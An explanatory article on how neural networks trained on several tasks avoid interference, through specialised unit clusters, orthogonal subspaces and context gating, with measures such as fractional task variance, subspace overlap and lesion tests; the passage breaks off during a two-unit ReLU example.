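# How neural networks trained on several tasks keep them from interfering: specialised units, orthogonal subspaces and rotation

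## Task subspaces, interference and how both are measured

An artificial neural network is a computer model made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by their connection weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The result is a single number, the unit's activity. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. In a recurrent network, the activities also feed back into the units at the next time step, which lets the network hold information over time. A transformer, the design behind current language models, passes activity through a stack of layers.

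Neuroscientists often train a single recurrent network on several short laboratory tasks, such as reporting the direction of a stimulus, reporting the opposite direction, or picking the stronger of two stimuli. Since the stimuli can be the same in every task, the network also receives a context input (sometimes called a rule input) that specifies which task to perform. The tasks share one set of weights, so activity or learning that belongs to one task can disrupt another, which is called interference. Trained networks limit interference in several ways. They may use different units for different tasks, use the same units in patterns that do not disturb each other, or rotate the activity that stores an item away from the patterns that new input produces.

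### Population activity as a point in space

The population activity is the list of all N units' activities at one moment. One can treat it as a point in a space with N axes, one per unit, where lengths and angles work as they do in two dimensions. As the network performs a task, the point moves, usually along far fewer than N directions. These directions define the task subspace.

Most of what follows uses the dot product, which multiplies two vectors (lists of numbers) entry by entry and adds up the results. For two vectors of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at a right angle. Vectors at a right angle are called orthogonal. A network's output is the dot product of its population activity and a vector of output weights, called a readout, so changes in activity orthogonal to those weights don't change the output.

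### Interference while the network runs and while it learns

Suppose task A produces its answer through a readout along a unit vector w, and task B's activity has size a along a unit vector u. The readout picks up a(w·u) = a cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and u. At 60 degrees, half of task B's activity leaks into task A's answer. At 80 degrees about 17 percent does, and at 90 degrees none does. This leak matters whenever both activities are present at once, for instance when a new stimulus arrives while the network still holds an old one in memory. In a recurrent network, the leaked activity also feeds back and may grow or die away.

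The other kind of interference can occur even when the network handles the tasks at different times. Suppose a layer with weights W turns an input x into an output Wx, and e is the error, the desired output minus the actual one. Gradient descent, the standard training rule, reduces the squared error by changing the weights by ΔW = η e xᵀ, where η is a small number called the learning rate. This also changes the output for an input x′ from another task, by ΔW x′ = η e (x·x′). With η = 0.1, e = 1 and inputs of length 1, the output for x moves by 0.1. The output for x′ moves by 0.05 if x′ is at 60 degrees to x, and does not move if the angle is 90 degrees. Over many thousands of training steps, such small shifts can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier task through training on a later one.

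Leakage depends on the angle between task B's activity and task A's readout, while spill-over in learning depends on the angle between the two tasks' activities. A network that starts with no leakage can therefore develop it through spill-over. For example, suppose a network of two units has a task A readout of (1, 0), task A activity of (0.71, 0.71) and task B activity of (0, 1). Nothing leaks at first. One learning step on task A with η e = 0.1 changes the readout to (1.07, 0.07), after which 7 percent of task B's activity leaks into task A's output.

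Orthogonality also matters less for running a network than for training it. Suppose task A's activity lies along (1, 0) and task B's along (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees apart. A readout along (1, 0) picks up 0.6 of task B's signal, but a readout along (0.8, −0.6) picks up none of it and keeps 0.8 of task A's. In general, a readout that cancels the other task keeps sin θ of the wanted signal, where θ is the angle between the two directions. A network can therefore use subspaces that aren't orthogonal, but its signal will be weaker relative to the noise. Changing the readout direction doesn't prevent interference during plain gradient descent, because that interference depends on x·x′, which is determined by the activities alone.

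None of these calculations determines whether the effect is harmful. In *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, Xia (2026) considers a model fine-tuned separately on several tasks and adds up the resulting weight changes. Where two tasks' changes act on the same input direction, they may cancel, or they may add, which is benign if both tasks need the same change. Overlap therefore makes interference possible, but whether it occurs depends on what the tasks require.

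### Explicit and implicit modularity

Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, distinguish two ways a network can separate contexts. In explicit modularity, each context has its own subpopulation of units, which are nearly inactive in other contexts. In implicit modularity, the same units take part in every context, but the activity for each context lies in its own subspace, orthogonal to the others. Explicit modularity implies implicit modularity, because different units correspond to different axes and the axes are orthogonal, but the reverse does not hold. A representation can also be unstructured, in which case context mixes with every other variable and has no special subspace of its own. Which of the three training produces depends partly on the form of the input and the number of tasks.

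Johnston and Fusi describe the implicit form as a rotated version of the explicit one. Suppose a network has two units. Task A moves unit 1 between +1 and −1 while unit 2 stays at zero, and task B moves unit 2 while unit 1 stays at zero. Task A's activity is then ±(1, 0) and task B's is ±(0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives ±(0.71, 0.71) for task A and ±(−0.71, 0.71) for task B. The two are still at right angles, so a readout along (0.71, 0.71) still picks up all of task A and none of task B, and learning one task still doesn't affect the other. But each unit now varies between +0.71 and −0.71 in both tasks, so an experimenter who records them one at a time finds two identical, unspecialised units. Mixed selectivity, which is a unit's response to combinations of task variables, therefore doesn't show that a network lacks modules, though neuroscientists have often read it that way.

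Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this point into a graded test. They look for a transformation that splits the population activity into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. The strictest version allows only reordering the units, which tests for explicit modularity. The second allows rotating the activity, which tests for implicit modularity. The loosest allows any invertible linear map within a bound on how much it stretches, so the two parts need not be orthogonal. Separation that appears only in the loosest version fits neither of Johnston and Fusi's terms, but it can keep tasks apart while the network runs, as the slanted readout above shows.

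### Measures on single units

The simplest measure is task variance, which is computed by running the network without noise on all the stimulus conditions of one task, taking the variance of a unit's activity across conditions at each moment, and averaging over time. A unit whose activity depends on the stimulus in task A has a high task variance TV(A), whatever the form of the dependence. A unit that only signals which task is on has zero task variance, because its activity is the same in every condition. In brain recordings, noise adds to the variance, and experimenters can estimate how much by shuffling the trial labels and recomputing the variance.

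Fractional task variance compares two tasks:

FTV(A, B) = (TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B))

The ratio (TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B)), where TV is a unit's variance within a task, runs from −1 for a unit that varies only in task B to +1 for a unit that varies only in task A. A unit with TV(A) = 0.09 and TV(B) = 0.01 scores 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. Researchers usually plot the distribution of scores across all units. Two peaks near −1 and +1 mean that separate groups of units handle the two tasks, and a single peak near zero means that most units take part equally in both. Researchers used the measure this way in an experiment on networks trained on twenty tasks. Because the measure is a ratio, an almost silent unit with variances of 0.0009 and 0.0001 also scores 0.8, so researchers first drop units whose activity is below a threshold.

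These scores can fail to detect task separation once the population activity is rotated. In the two-unit example, the scores are +1 and −1 before the rotation and 0 and 0 afterwards, when both variances of each unit are 0.5. Multiplying the activity by a random rotation and recomputing the scores also gives a baseline, since the rotation leaves every angle between subspaces unchanged. If the real network's scores are more extreme than the rotated ones, its separation follows the unit axes.

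Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on eleven tasks and compared two with nothing obvious in common, responding away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with the softplus activation function, which is never negative and has no upper limit, 74 percent of the units had a score beyond ±0.5, meaning that their variance in one task was at least three times their variance in the other. Only 30 percent did in networks with tanh, which levels off at −1 and +1. A search that could rotate the activity still found two subspaces in the tanh networks whose removal harmed one task far more than the other, even though these networks have no clear modules by the usual reading of the scores.

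Johnston and Fusi use a coarser measure, the fraction of units active in one context and nearly silent in the other, along with a population measure they call subspace specialization. In an unstructured representation, activity falls in different subspaces for the two contexts, but also for the two values of any other variable. Subspace specialization therefore compares the overlap across contexts with the average overlap across the other variables, on a logarithmic scale, and is zero when they are equal. A positive value with few units active in only one context indicates implicit modularity.

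### Subspace overlap and its chance level

To measure overlap directly, first estimate each task's subspace. The common method is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activity varies most. Keep the first r of them, each of length 1 and at right angles to the rest, as the columns of a matrix Vᵢ for task i. The overlap of tasks i and j is

O = ‖VᵢᵀVⱼ‖² / r

or in words: take the dot product of every direction of one task with every direction of the other, square them all, add them up and divide by r. The result is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. It equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which one gets by finding the closest pair of directions in the two subspaces, then the closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. For subspaces of unequal size, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) scales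 the score by the dimension of the smaller one, so that 1 means that the larger subspace contains it.

Suppose that activity in task A varies along the axes of units 1 and 2, and activity in task B varies along the axis of unit 3 and the direction that combines 0.6 of unit 2 with 0.8 of unit 4. Of the four dot products between a direction from A and a direction from B, three are zero and one is 0.6. The overlap is the sum of their squares divided by the number of dimensions in each subspace, which is 0.36/2 = 0.18.

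Whether an overlap of 0.18 is above or below chance depends on the number of units, n. The squared entries of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, as does the vector's squared cosine with any fixed direction. The overlap between two r-dimensional subspaces is the sum of r² such squared cosines divided by r, so its expected value for random subspaces is r/n. With r = 2 and 4 units, this is 0.5, so 0.18 is well below chance. With 256 units, it is 0.008, so 0.18 is about 23 times chance.

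With r = 1, the same formula gives a typical cosine of about 1/√n, or 0.06 for 256 units, which is an angle of more than 86 degrees. Unrelated directions are therefore nearly orthogonal in a network of ordinary size, and near-right angles between tasks are only what chance would produce. An overlap clearly above chance is more informative. Xia compared the weight changes from training one image model on eight different tasks. With r = 16 and 768 input dimensions, the overlap expected by chance is 0.021, but the average pair of tasks had an overlap of 0.179 and the least similar pair 0.130. The tasks thus shared directions more than chance can explain. Language tasks had nearly the same average overlap, 0.142, but for them Xia's method of deleting the shared directions did worse than adding up the changes. The overlap score does not show whether two tasks interfere along a shared direction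 or both benefit from it.

Training can make subspaces orthogonal even when their overlap is no lower than chance. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers to continue sequences of symbols from a few frequent sources. They then compared the subspace that represents those familiar sources with the directions that matter for predicting unfamiliar ones. In the layers where the two were nearly orthogonal, their overlap was between 0.004 and 0.025. The average for 2,000 random subspaces of the same size in the 128-dimensional activity was about 0.016, so the low overlap alone didn't show that training had separated them. Early in training, however, the overlap at one of these layers was five to nine times chance, and it fell as the model learned to handle unfamiliar sources. Removing the learned directions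 for unfamiliar sources also raised the prediction error, while removing random directions orthogonal to the familiar subspace had almost no effect.

The measured overlap between two subspaces can depend on how the subspaces are estimated. Yan and colleagues estimated the subspace for unfamiliar sources in two ways. The first used the directions from which a regression could decode the sequence's statistics, and the second used the directions that most harmed the prediction when changed. In one layer, the first estimate had an overlap of 0.995 with the familiar subspace, while the second had an overlap of 0.004. Principal components might have given yet another result.

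Noise has the opposite effect from chance, making subspaces look less aligned than they are. If two tasks use exactly the same direction, but the error in each estimate of it is as long as the true vector, the errors will be nearly orthogonal to the true vector and to each other. The cosine between the two estimates is then about 1/2, so they appear to be 60 degrees apart. This is a serious concern for recordings from neurons. *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (2022), an analysis of neurons during choices between two offers, addressed it by fitting competing models to each neuron. One contained only noise, one implied parallel subspaces for the offers, and one included an interaction term that implied non-parallel subspaces. A simpler safeguard is to estimate the same subspace twice from separate halves of the data. Yan and colleagues found overlaps of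 0.92 to 0.999 between such halves, so noise is unlikely to have distorted their estimates much.

Published scores are not always comparable either. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a language model calculates with months and other cyclic concepts, averages the cosines rather than their squares. A cosine between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the same pair of subspaces gets a higher score, and so do random pairs. The study therefore computes its own baseline from 1,000 random pairs of 16-dimensional subspaces.

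### Dimension, decoding and dissimilarity

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the activity fills. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ². Two equal variances give 4/2 = 2, and variances of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1/0.82, about 1.2. Computing the ratio for each task separately does not measure how separate the tasks are, because two tasks that fill two dimensions each may fill the same two. If the variances are equal and the two tasks' activity is pooled after subtracting each task's average, the ratio is 2 when the planes coincide and 4 when they are orthogonal. Rotation does not change the ratio, so it cannot distinguish explicit from implicit modularity. The number of conditions also limits the ratio, whatever the network, because activity averages from eight conditions can fill at most seven dimensions.

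Decoding across tasks tests whether two tasks store a variable in the same way. Researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable, say left or right, from the activity in task A, then apply it unchanged in task B. High accuracy means the tasks share a code. For a balanced choice between two options, chance is 50 percent, and a score well below that suggests that the code has flipped. A score at chance is harder to interpret. If left and right are −1 and +1 along some direction in task A, and 2 and 4 along the same direction in task B, a classifier with its threshold at zero labels every trial in task B "right" and scores 50 percent, although the direction is identical. Subtracting each task's average activity first prevents this error.

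A classifier that identifies the task from the activity is even weaker evidence. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) describes image models in which faces, whole people and objects were linearly separable, yet the largest principal angles between their subspaces were below 0.001. The groups occupied different places within almost the same subspace. The small angles may be partly due to how the subspaces were defined, which was by keeping enough components to explain 99 percent of the variance. If that takes most of the available dimensions, large angles become impossible.

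Another approach measures the distance between the population activities for every pair of conditions within a task and collects these distances in a dissimilarity matrix. It then correlates the matrices of two tasks and shuffles the condition labels to estimate the correlation expected by chance. A high correlation means that the tasks arrange their conditions in the same shape, but they may still use different subspaces, because rotation preserves distances. For example, two identical rings in orthogonal planes have perfectly correlated matrices. Detecting the separation also requires the distances between conditions of different tasks. For two rings of radius 1 around the same centre, these all equal √2 if the rings lie in orthogonal planes, but range from 0 to 2 if they lie in the same plane.

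Comparing the shape of activity also leaves out how one state leads to the next. *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) tests two established methods that compare the geometric shape of activity over time, and a newer one, Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), that compares the rules by which activity moves between states. The recurrent networks had been trained on none, some or all of the parts of a compound task. Networks trained on more of the parts should be more similar to networks trained on the whole task, and only DSA ranked them in that order. On simulated signals, DSA had only a slight advantage, and when there should have been no difference, its score was the furthest from zero.

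### Lesions

All the measures so far describe activity but don't show whether the network uses it. Lesions test this by silencing a group of units, or by removing a subspace V from the population activity h (replacing h with h − VVᵀh at every step), and then measuring which tasks the network performs worse. The strongest pattern is a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A but not task B and another does the reverse. Saha and colleagues summarise it in an index equal to the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative.

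The test used networks that receive motion and colour evidence together and must report one or the other. Intact accuracy was 87.2 percent in both contexts. Removing the motion subspace reduced motion accuracy to 50.8 percent and colour accuracy to 83.6 percent. Removing the colour subspace reduced motion accuracy to 84.6 percent and colour accuracy to 55.8 percent. As proportions, the intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314 and the unintended drops are 0.036 and 0.026, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. The index can in principle approach 1, but guessing between two options gives 50 percent accuracy, so these networks could score at most about 0.37. Only the slanted subspaces gave this result. Reordering the units and rotating the activity both left the index near zero.

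For the pair of unrelated tasks in tanh networks described earlier, the index was 0.00 for groups of units chosen by fractional task variance, 0.37 for rotated subspaces and 0.47 for slanted ones. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because each looser search started from the result of a stricter one and kept the best version it found, which favoured the looser searches. The controls are stronger evidence. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 on average and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the real maps. Pairs of tasks that share a computation never scored above about 0.05, even at the most favourable setting.

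The same networks show that a direction can predict a variable well even when the network barely relies on it. A regression found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion and another that predicted the colour, each accounting for about three quarters of the variance. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.03 ± 0.10, but two random directions in a network of 256 units would give about the same value. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

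It is just as easy to make the opposite error and discard a low-variance direction that the output depends on. If activity has a standard deviation of 0.1 along one direction and 1 along another, the first accounts for about 1 percent of the variance, and an analysis that keeps only the largest components discards it. But if the readout weights the first by 10 and the second by 0, the output depends entirely on the discarded direction. Xia concedes that, for weight changes too, a direction that carries little of one task's change may still be necessary to that task.

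Lesion tests can also mislead. If two subspaces hold the same information, removing either may have no effect, even though the network uses both. A large lesion can also push the network into states it never visits on its own, and the damage is then weak evidence about normal operation. Yan and colleagues subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the component they were testing, which reverses it rather than deleting it. They therefore applied an equally strong subtraction to the same number of random directions, and the difference between the two effects is the evidence.

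## Clusters of units in recurrent networks trained on twenty tasks

The best-known evidence that training can divide tasks among groups of units comes from a 2019 study by Xiao-Jing Wang's group at New York University, which devised task variance and its fractional form for the study. The group wanted to know whether a network that performs many tasks sets aside units for each one, uses every unit in every task, or does something in between. Recordings from animals couldn't settle this, because experimenters mostly trained each animal on a single task. In the Simons Foundation's plain-language article about the study, *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility*, group member Guangyu Robert Yang recalls that the project began with the question of why the brain has multiple areas.

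The study also examined whether the networks are compositional, meaning that they build tasks from parts that other tasks also use. This is separate from whether units form clusters (groups of units active in the same subset of tasks). If every task has its own units, the network has clusters but no shared parts. Rotating the activity of a clustered, compositional network removes the clusters but leaves the network compositional.

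### One network, twenty tasks

Each standard network had 256 recurrent softplus units and 85 inputs: one fixation signal, two rings of 32 stimulus inputs, and 20 context inputs, one per task. Each input on a ring has a preferred direction, so a stimulus at 90 degrees produces a bump of activity centred on the inputs that prefer 90 degrees. The two rings represent two modalities, such as motion and colour. The network produced its response on a third ring of 32 outputs and kept one further output high while it was supposed to withhold a response. A trial counted as correct if the network produced no response before the signal and then responded within 36 degrees of the target.

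The twenty tasks belong to five families. In the three Go tasks, the network responds in the direction of the stimulus. Depending on the task, it responds as soon as the stimulus appears, when the fixation signal ends, or after a delay without the stimulus. The three Anti tasks are the same except that the network responds in the opposite direction. In the five decision tasks, the network picks the stronger of two stimuli. Decision 1 and Decision 2 each present the stimuli in one modality. Context 1 and Context 2 present them in two modalities, and the network must ignore one. The fifth task requires adding up the evidence from both modalities. The five delayed decision tasks put a delay between the two stimuli. In the four matching tasks, the network compares two successive stimuli, by exact direction or by category (which half of the circle they fall in), and responds only to matches or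 only to non-matches.

Researchers still use this set of tasks. One of the three test datasets in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) contains simulated recordings from a network trained on a similar set. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) trains networks of 256 units on 18 of the original twenty tasks, one task after another.

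In most of Wang's experiments, training mixed all the tasks at random and could change every weight. Context 1 and Context 2 had to appear five times as often as the other tasks, because networks otherwise settled on a shortcut that ignored the context and added up both modalities. The two modalities favour the same answer in about half of the trials. The shortcut is right in all of these and in about half of the rest, which gives an accuracy of 75 percent. With the extra trials, single networks learned all twenty tasks. One could hold a direction in memory for up to five seconds, fifty times the time constant of a single unit. Networks with 128 to 512 units gave similar results.

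### Clusters and what lesions did to them

To find clusters, the group computed each unit's task variance in all twenty tasks and divided the twenty values by the largest. This gave each unit a profile of numbers between 0 and 1 showing which tasks it took part in, regardless of its overall level of activity. The group then used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort units with similar profiles into a chosen number of clusters. They tried every number from 2 to 30 and kept the one that gave the best separation. They scored separation for each unit as 1 − d₁/d₂, where d₁ is its average distance to units in its own cluster and d₂ is its average distance to units in the nearest other cluster.

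The example network had about 15 clusters. Units in the same cluster could prefer different stimulus directions, so a cluster can cover the whole circle of directions and carry out a computation for any stimulus.

The group then silenced one cluster at a time by setting its outgoing weights to zero. One cluster was specialised for the Anti family, and two others for decisions in modality 1 and modality 2. Another cluster served both delayed and ordinary decisions, which suggests that the network used the same mechanism to compare stimuli whether or not a delay separated them. In a separate analysis by trial stage, the group found a cluster that was active during the response but barely active during the stimulus. There were fewer clusters than tasks, and one task could draw on several clusters. The units were therefore divided mainly by computation, such as reversing a direction or comparing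 two strengths, and tasks that needed the same computation shared units.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, repeated the experiment with 15 tasks and computed each unit's variance separately for the stimulus, memory and response periods of every task. Silencing one cluster harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In two memory tasks they examined closely, it severely disrupted activity during the response but barely changed activity during the stimulus. Saha and colleagues also confirmed that lesions have selective effects. In their softplus networks, removing the units identified using fractional task variance gave a double dissociation index of 0.59 for the Anti and Decision 1 tasks.

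### Five relationships between pairs of tasks

Twenty tasks form 190 pairs, and each pair has its own distribution of fractional task variance. Wang's group informally sorted the typical shapes of these distributions into five kinds.

| Relationship | Example pair | Distribution of scores across units |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Anti and Decision 1 | Peaks near −1 and +1, with few units in between |
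| Inclusive | Decision 1 and Delayed Decision 1 | Strongly skewed, with no units that vary only in Decision 1 |
| Mixed | Decision 1 and Context 1 | One broad peak around zero |
| Disjoint-equal | Context 1 and Context 2 | Peaks near −1, zero and +1 |
| Disjoint-mixed | Category match and category non-match | Many units in one task only, the rest spread between |

The inclusive pair seems to make sense, because the delayed task requires everything that Decision 1 does, plus memory. The mixed pair is harder to interpret, because even when the same units vary in both tasks, their activity in each task may lie in orthogonal subspaces.

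Randomly rotating the activity gave clearly different distributions, so the separation in these networks follows the unit axes. For the disjoint pair, the averages over 20 networks also closely matched the example network, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

### A circuit for ignoring one modality

The researchers used the pair with three peaks, Context 1 and Context 2, to study how a network avoids interference between two tasks with identical stimuli. They sorted the units by the share of their variance that fell in Context 1. Units in group 1 had more than 90 percent there, those in group 2 less than 10 percent, and those in the shared group between 40 and 60 percent. Silencing group 1 made the network fail at Context 1 but left the other tasks intact, and silencing group 2 did the same to Context 2. Silencing the shared group damaged every decision task.

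The connection weights suggest how the circuit works. In Context 1, the context input has strong negative weights onto group 2 and so suppresses it. The stimulus in modality 1 then excites group 1, whose units excite one another, inhibit group 2 further and excite the shared group. The stimulus in modality 2 would normally pass through group 2, but that group is now almost silent. The shared group compares the evidence it receives and drives the response. In Context 2, the other context input suppresses group 1, and the groups swap roles.

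The gate is incomplete because the shared group also receives direct input from both modalities. Relevant evidence therefore reaches the shared group by two routes and irrelevant evidence by one. The network presumably relies on this difference, though the study did not test this by cutting the direct route. The circuit uses separate units for the two tasks only where they conflict, in selecting evidence, and common units for the comparison that both require.

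### How general the clusters are

The results above are for softplus networks with one set of training choices. To see which choices matter, Wang's group trained 256 networks, one for every combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two ways of setting the initial weights, four strengths of a penalty on large weights and four strengths of a penalty on high activity.

The activation function affected the number of clusters much more than the other choices did. More than 80 percent of the networks with softplus or ReLU units (ReLU is zero for negative input and rises without limit for positive input) formed more than five clusters. About 80 percent of those with tanh or rectified tanh units (tanh with negative values set to zero) had two. Two was the minimum the method allowed, so this result may not reflect any real grouping.

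However, none of the plain recurrent networks with tanh or rectified tanh units learned all twenty tasks, so the results for these functions come entirely from the second architecture, a gated network in which additional signals control how fast each unit changes. This weakens the comparison. The gates alone cannot explain the result, since gated networks with softplus or ReLU units did form clusters, but they might have interacted with the activation function. Saha and colleagues' replication reduces this concern, because their plain tanh networks learned eleven tasks to over 95 percent accuracy and still had far fewer specialised units than softplus networks.

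Learning many tasks therefore does not always produce clusters of specialised units. Clusters in a softplus or ReLU network result partly from the activation function, so finding them does not show that multitasking requires them. The same caution applies to the brain, although the group considers activation functions without an upper limit, such as these two, the more realistic model of neurons.

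Driscoll and colleagues found that tanh networks do have modular organisation, correcting the conclusion that they have none. They compared the similarities between task periods across networks with different activation functions and found similar groupings in tanh networks. The 2019 method could not find these clusters because they did not line up with single units. Saha and colleagues later supported this for one pair of tasks by lesioning rotated subspaces.

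It is less clear which property of the activation function matters. Driscoll and colleagues attribute the alignment with units to activity that cannot go negative. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* fits that view, since networks with sigmoid units, which level off but stay positive, behaved more like ReLU networks than like tanh networks. But rectified tanh, which is also never negative, rarely produced clusters in the 2019 grid.

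Clusters also form in networks with more realistic wiring and a different kind of training. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, published by Wang's group in 2026, applied the method to a model of economic decisions. Its networks had 80 percent excitatory and 20 percent inhibitory units, and they learned five choice tasks from reward. Both kinds of unit formed a shared cluster, a cluster for choices among three options and a cluster for offers that arrive one after the other. Silencing either specialised cluster mainly harmed performance on its own task, while silencing the shared cluster harmed performance on all five. The networks used ReLU units, though, so the result doesn't show whether clusters would form with other activation functions.

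### Adding and subtracting context inputs

To study composition, Wang's group represented each task by an activity task vector, the average population activity over all stimuli at the end of the stimulus period. The difference between the Go and Delayed Go vectors was very similar to the difference between the Anti and Delayed Anti vectors. The difference between Context 1 and Context 2 also resembled the difference between their delayed versions. In both cases, the network seemed to represent a change in the task's demands as nearly the same shift in activity, regardless of the rest of the task.

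The group then tested whether the network could use this structure to perform a task. Normally one context input is set to 1 and the rest to 0. The group instead set Anti and Delayed Go to 1 and Go to −1, and the network performed Delayed Anti well. Context inputs add up before they reach the activation function, so one can treat each as a vector of weights. If Go contributes g, Delayed Go contributes g + d and Anti contributes a, then

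Anti + Delayed Go − Go = a + (g + d) − g = a + d,

which is the Anti instruction plus the demand for a delay. Leaving out the subtraction gives a + g + d, in which the instructions to respond towards the stimulus and away from it conflict, and the network failed. The weights from the context inputs showed the same additive pattern. A second combination, Delayed Context 2 + Context 1 − Context 2, also made the network perform Delayed Context 1. The results were similar when each task's instruction was spread over many context inputs.

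This result is more modest than it may seem, because the networks had already learned Delayed Anti with its own context input during training, and only the combination of inputs was new.

The arithmetic also failed for the matching tasks. Category match + exact non-match − category non-match should leave an instruction to respond to exact matches, but the network could not perform that task. When Driscoll and colleagues' networks compared a stimulus with an earlier one for an exact match or non-match, their activity followed patterns that no other task shared. If the 2019 networks were similar, they had no common component for the arithmetic to add or remove, which could explain the failure.

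A stronger test is to leave a task out of the original training. Wang's group trained networks on Go, Delayed Go and Anti, or on three context-dependent decision tasks, and then trained them on Delayed Anti. The networks first trained on Go, Delayed Go and Anti learned it much faster, even when only the weights from the context input could change. Driscoll and colleagues obtained the same result with a comparable task after training on the other 14. They also found that training on two tasks beforehand was enough, one that involved reversing direction and one that involved memory. For the two exact-matching tasks, training only the context input weights worked less well than training the full network.

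In *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (2018), Yang, Ganichev and colleagues looked for clusters and composition in a larger system. Their dataset, COG, has 44 tasks built from eight basic operations, such as selecting an object, reading its colour or comparing two attributes. The network receives a short sequence of images and a written instruction, which may refer to an object in an earlier image. Separate parts process the images, the words and the remembered locations, and a recurrent controller directs them. The best network answered 93.7 percent of the test questions correctly.

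The controller's units fell into clusters when the researchers sorted them by normalised task variance. They also plotted the controller's average activity for six tasks and found a shared direction that separated questions about shape from questions about colour. They call these analyses preliminary. They did not silence the clusters, so the analyses do not show whether particular tasks depended on them. Using ReLU units may have made clusters more likely here too.

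The behavioural evidence is stronger. Yang and Ganichev's team trained ten networks on each set of 43 tasks, then tested them on the task left out, without further training. Accuracy averaged 85.4 percent on the left-out tasks, against 95.7 percent on trained tasks and 26.7 percent by chance. These figures use the best of the ten networks for each task, so a typical network would do worse. Unlike the 2019 networks, these received instructions made of familiar words, which indicated how a new task was related to the old ones. A network with a separate context input for each task has to learn what a new input means before it can reuse what it learned from other tasks.

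### Learning in sequence, and comparison with the brain

Animals usually learn laboratory tasks one after another. Wang's group imitated this with seven tasks, from Go to Context 1 and Context 2, and 400,000 trials for each. Plain training overwrote earlier tasks. The group therefore compared it with a method that estimates how much each weight has helped to reduce the error on past tasks and adds a penalty for changing the important ones:

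penalty = c Σ Ωₖ(θₖ − θ̃ₖ)²

Here θₖ is the current value of weight k, θ̃ₖ its value at the end of the previous task, Ωₖ its estimated importance, and c the overall strength of the protection. After learning five more tasks, networks trained with the penalty could still perform Delayed Go well, but they took much longer to learn the difficult context tasks. The group also had to make the evidence in the decision tasks ten times stronger for this training to work.

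Protecting the weights also changed how the tasks were distributed across units. With plain sequential training, the scores for Context 1 and Context 2 had three clear peaks. With protected weights, most units fell in a single peak around zero, with only small peaks at the ends. Networks in which only some of the weights could change had a similar distribution. Protection apparently leaves the network less freedom to form new groups of units dedicated to one task, so existing units are reused for additional tasks. The separation into neat clusters therefore depends on the order of training as well as on the activation function.

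The group compared these distributions with recordings from two monkeys that judged either motion or colour, depending on the context. The recordings came from the frontal eye field, a part of the frontal cortex involved in directing gaze. The neurons' scores formed one broad peak, like those of the networks with protected weights. The group concluded that even after months of training, adult brains may not develop the best circuit for a new task, because they also have to preserve earlier learning. Yang describes such representations as compromises, according to the Simons Foundation.

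That explanation is plausible, but others also fit the recordings. Tanh networks trained on all tasks together also have scores concentrated around zero. Noise also pushes scores toward zero. A neuron with true variances of 0.09 and 0.01 scores 0.8, but if noise adds 0.05 to each, the score drops to 0.08/0.20 = 0.4. The group averaged the trials into four conditions instead of the original 36 to reduce this effect. The recordings also covered only two contexts of one decision task, while the networks were trained on twenty tasks.

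More recent recordings show more varied results. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, trained mice to compare two tones and report after a delay whether they matched. They found four clusters among 515 neurons recorded in the medial prefrontal cortex and three among 241 in the posterior parietal cortex. In the prefrontal cortex, one cluster mainly distinguished the tones while they played. Another carried the memory of the first tone and later of the planned response. Clusters in the parietal cortex were less specialised, and several combined information about the tones and the response. These clusters belong to steps within one task, so they are closer to Driscoll and colleagues' task periods than to the original clusters across tasks.

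Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, recorded neural activity in monkeys that switched between three related tasks. This kind of experiment was missing in 2019. The same subspaces of neural activity carried the relevant information in several tasks, but were engaged differently in each. This supports the idea that brains reuse parts of one task in another, although a shared subspace need not belong to a cluster of neurons.

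## How a context signal sends tasks into separate subspaces

In the networks trained by Wang's group, the context input suppressed the units that carried the irrelevant modality. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues found the same principle in a simpler network without recurrent connections (*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, 2022). They examined when training produces it and looked for its effects in human brain scans and monkey recordings.

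### Opposed context weights and the ReLU

Suppose a stimulus has two features, x and y, and the network must output x in context A and y in context B. Many units in its hidden layer have a positive weight from one context signal and a negative weight from the other, so one context raises the unit's total input and the other pushes it below zero. The ReLU sets negative input to zero, which silences a different set of units in each context. The units that stay active are connected only to the feature that matters in that context.

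Two units are enough to show how this works:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 2A − 2B)

h₂ = ReLU(y − 2A + 2B)

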